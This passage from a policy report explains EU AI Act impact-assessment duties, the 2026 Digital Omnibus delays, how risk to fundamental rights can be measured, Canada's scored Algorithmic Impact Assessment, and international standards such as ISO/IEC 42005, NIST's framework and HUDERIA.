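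A deployer can also find it hard to check what the provider tells it. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak notes that an employer remains responsible for how it uses an AI system even when dependence on proprietary technology limits what it can inspect. The deployer has most influence before it signs a contract, when it can still demand error rates for the people it serves. Lewis and colleagues observe that the law does not define what role, if any, the Article 27 assessment has in public procurement. A city that waits until after the purchase to do the assessment could find a problem and have no contractual right to a remedy.

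National bodies that protect fundamental rights could combine the provider's information with the deployer's. Under the Act, they can obtain documents from either one through the market supervisor. An equality body could then compare the test data with the district's population. But it would need to know what to look for, and nobody has to show it the documents before the city starts using the system.

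### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed all these high-risk duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Since Article 27 concerns only listed uses, the first compulsory assessments are due in December 2027.

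Under the amendment, a deployer doing a rights assessment under Article 27 may refer to the relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment or copy them in. The original article said that the rights assessment should "complement" the data protection assessment. The amendment didn't change who has to do a rights assessment or the six items it must contain. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the official template, which must allow deployers to reuse the data protection assessment in these ways. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation on a draft.

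This could save a lot of work. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool* counts 25 high-risk conditions on the Act's list, of which 22 also require a data protection assessment and three sometimes do. But data protection assessments typically begin with what could happen to personal data, such as unauthorised access or loss, and then consider the consequences for people, so a city that copied one might describe leaks thoroughly but overlook the three-minute reviews.

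The template's wording will also matter because a template's design can affect how people perceive a system's risks and whom they consider responsible for possible harm. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, describes earlier research that found both effects among students who tried three assessment templates while playing roles in an organisation.

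Article 9 is unchanged, but the EU has narrowed its scope. The Commission can now limit how the article applies to AI in certain products where other safety laws give equal or better protection. Machinery now falls under a separate regime, which requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules.

The amendment also clarifies which parts of a product count as safety components. AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation, with no effect on safety, doesn't count, but AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety does. The software that neglected David's lift is hard to classify. Its owner might call it a tool for efficient maintenance, while a lawyer for David could reply that passengers would be in danger if it stopped ordering repairs. But that argument depends on what would happen if the software failed,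 and the software was working when it neglected David's lift.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the Act's duties for it begin, the Act will generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit scoring product without an Article 27 assessment, even if it started offering loans to people whose credit risk the model predicts poorly. A test based on design suits a machine that does the same job everywhere, but an impact assessor would be just as concerned about a change in the customers.

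### Duties for general-purpose models

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendment didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models. All providers of these models must prepare technical documentation and give businesses that build on the models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce "systemic risks".

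The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and could have large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It therefore starts from capability, as the AI laboratories do. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, adds detail. Companies that sign it must always consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four categories for systemic risks. Signatories must also look for other risks of several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, but only those that meet the definition of "systemic".

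A mediocre program that sorts benefit claims wouldn't meet it, but the Act covers that program because of what it is used for. Its builder has to follow Article 9, and the welfare office has to follow Article 27. This division between capability tests and the older approaches is reasonable as long as the builder learns enough about the underlying model.

The Omnibus strengthened one of the rules on sharing that knowledge. If a business changes another company's AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, the business becomes the system's new provider. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", wording similar to that of an FMEA. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could include this restriction in its terms, and a customer who ignored it would have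 to identify the failure modes without the developer's help.

The code of practice also addresses the problem of risks that nobody owns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which providers assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring that it is effective. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Many of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed would have welcomed such a rule, but it covers only the developers of the most capable models.

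### Can a formula measure harm to rights?

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An engineer can apply this definition fairly easily to a train door that might break someone's arm. It is harder to put a number on a loss of privacy or an unfair hearing, and some legal scholars doubt that such harms should be quantified.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that rights and quantification are compatible, because the Act has to distinguish systems that need regulation from those that don't, which requires comparing risks. They accept that the three main terms in the Act's definition of risk (probability, severity and combination) each have several meanings, and that a company could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing the meanings that suit it.

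*Probability* depends on what the assessor counts as an event. If a program wrongly refuses one benefit claim in 10,000, the chance of a mistake is 0.01% for any one claim, but the chance of at least one mistake in a year is about 86% in an office that handles 20,000 claims a year, if mistakes are independent. A company can also get a low figure by collecting little data. If it tests 300 claims and finds no wrongful refusals, it might report a probability of zero. But a program with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test about one time in 20, and would wrongly refuse about 200 claims a year in the same office. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability in several ways, including using the upper end of the plausible range so that a company with little evidence can't report a low risk.

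*Severity* is harder to measure because many harms to rights are intangible and people experience them differently. Courts sometimes value these harms in money. For example, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to another country. But money is a poor measure of harm to free expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example from low to very high, as several researchers have proposed, including the law professor Mantelero. His *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out the elements of a model assessment.

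The simplest *combination* multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. A terrible but very unlikely harm can receive the same score as a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues find that severity instead comes first under the Act. With some exceptions, the Act bans the police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric data, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. Probability matters later, when it may justify a lower classification. They also weigh a system's purpose and the cost of regulation, which helps explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

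*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* recommends legal argument rather than calculation. Assessors describe the situations in which an organisation might use a system, starting with general ones and adding detail. For each situation, they identify the obligations and rights involved and decide which should prevail if they conflict. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning new information can overturn them. An assessor might accept a fraud check because it protects public money, then reject it on learning that claimants can't correct mistakes in their records, a reason that multiplying two scores wouldn't show.

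The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gasiola and colleagues rank the severity of harms instead of putting a price on them, and accept that damage to the core of a right outweighs any purpose a system might serve. Their opponents still need to know how often things go wrong. The city can't judge whether its fraud check is proportionate without knowing that it will wrongly flag 460 people rather than 145.

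The formula is least useful when using the system as intended violates people's rights. If a welfare office gives nobody a way to appeal, every claimant who is wrongly refused loses the right to appeal. The probability of that loss is 100%, so estimating it does not help an assessor decide whether the arrangement is acceptable.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), Mantelero's advice to researchers on EU-funded projects, offers a practical compromise. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports that an assessor rates likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Averaging could hide a serious problem, since one right scored 4 and four scored 1 would have a mean of only 1.6. Rijo's headline attributes the method to the Commission, but Mantelero's note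 carries a notice that it isn't official EU guidance. The Catalan data protection authority has also released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026).

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, and must publish the results. The answers to the risk questions produce a raw score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the rules in force in 2025, level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75%, and level IV anything higher.

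Another set of questions covers mitigation, including consultation, data quality and ways to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation gets 15% off its raw score. A raw score of 55% puts a system at level III, where a person has to make the final decision. The discount lowers that score to 46.75% (55% × 0.85), which puts the system at level II, where the software can decide alone. With the same discount, a system with a raw score of 60% gets 51% and remains at level III. Good consultation and clean data are valuable, but it isn't obvious that they make up for removing the person.

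The questionnaire has an advantage over the EU's division of duties because one organisation must answer questions about both the system and its effects. A department gets a higher risk score if the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain, which counts against using products it can't see inside. But the score is based on answers to a fixed set of questions, so it won't reflect mismatched documents if no question covers them.

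### International standards and voluntary frameworks

ISO and IEC cover the two approaches in separate standards. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies general risk management to AI. It builds on a standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. A company could follow ISO/IEC 23894 carefully and conclude that the main risk of a biased hiring tool is a lawsuit. Under ISO/IEC 42005, it would look at the effects on applicants. Neither standard is enough to show that a provider has met Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which concerns the risks a particular product poses to other people.

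A company can use both documents to support compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard is commercially important because outside auditors can certify companies against it. Bogucka and colleagues report that it requires organisations to assess how their systems could affect people and society, including effects on human rights, legal position and life opportunities. The certificate covers the company's management processes, so it doesn't prove that a particular product is safe.

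In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under its four functions, an organisation *governs* by assigning responsibilities, *maps* the setting and the possible effects on people, *measures* the risks it has found, and *manages* them in order of priority. Mapping resembles the start of an impact assessment, while measuring and managing are closer to engineering. An organisation can apply the framework to systems it built or bought. It can also write a profile for a particular use, comparing how it manages risks now with how it wants to manage them. The framework does not prescribe a method for tracing a harm to its cause.

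The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method is also voluntary, but it supports a treaty, the Council's 2024 convention on AI. Countries that join the convention must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each country can choose its own method. Unlike Article 27, HUDERIA includes a stage for engaging with affected people and an early decision about whether to continue, so a city could use it to prepare a more thorough assessment than EU law requires.

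An organisation that falls under several of these schemes may want a single document for all of them. Bogucka and colleagues designed a template that draws on the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with help from 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They filled it in for an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Another eight practitioners and five compliance experts then rated it about 4 out of 5 on average for completeness, breadth and adaptability, and found it more complete than a typical report. They judged how well it presented information, and the study didn't test whether a team using it would discover a harm that the typical report had missed.
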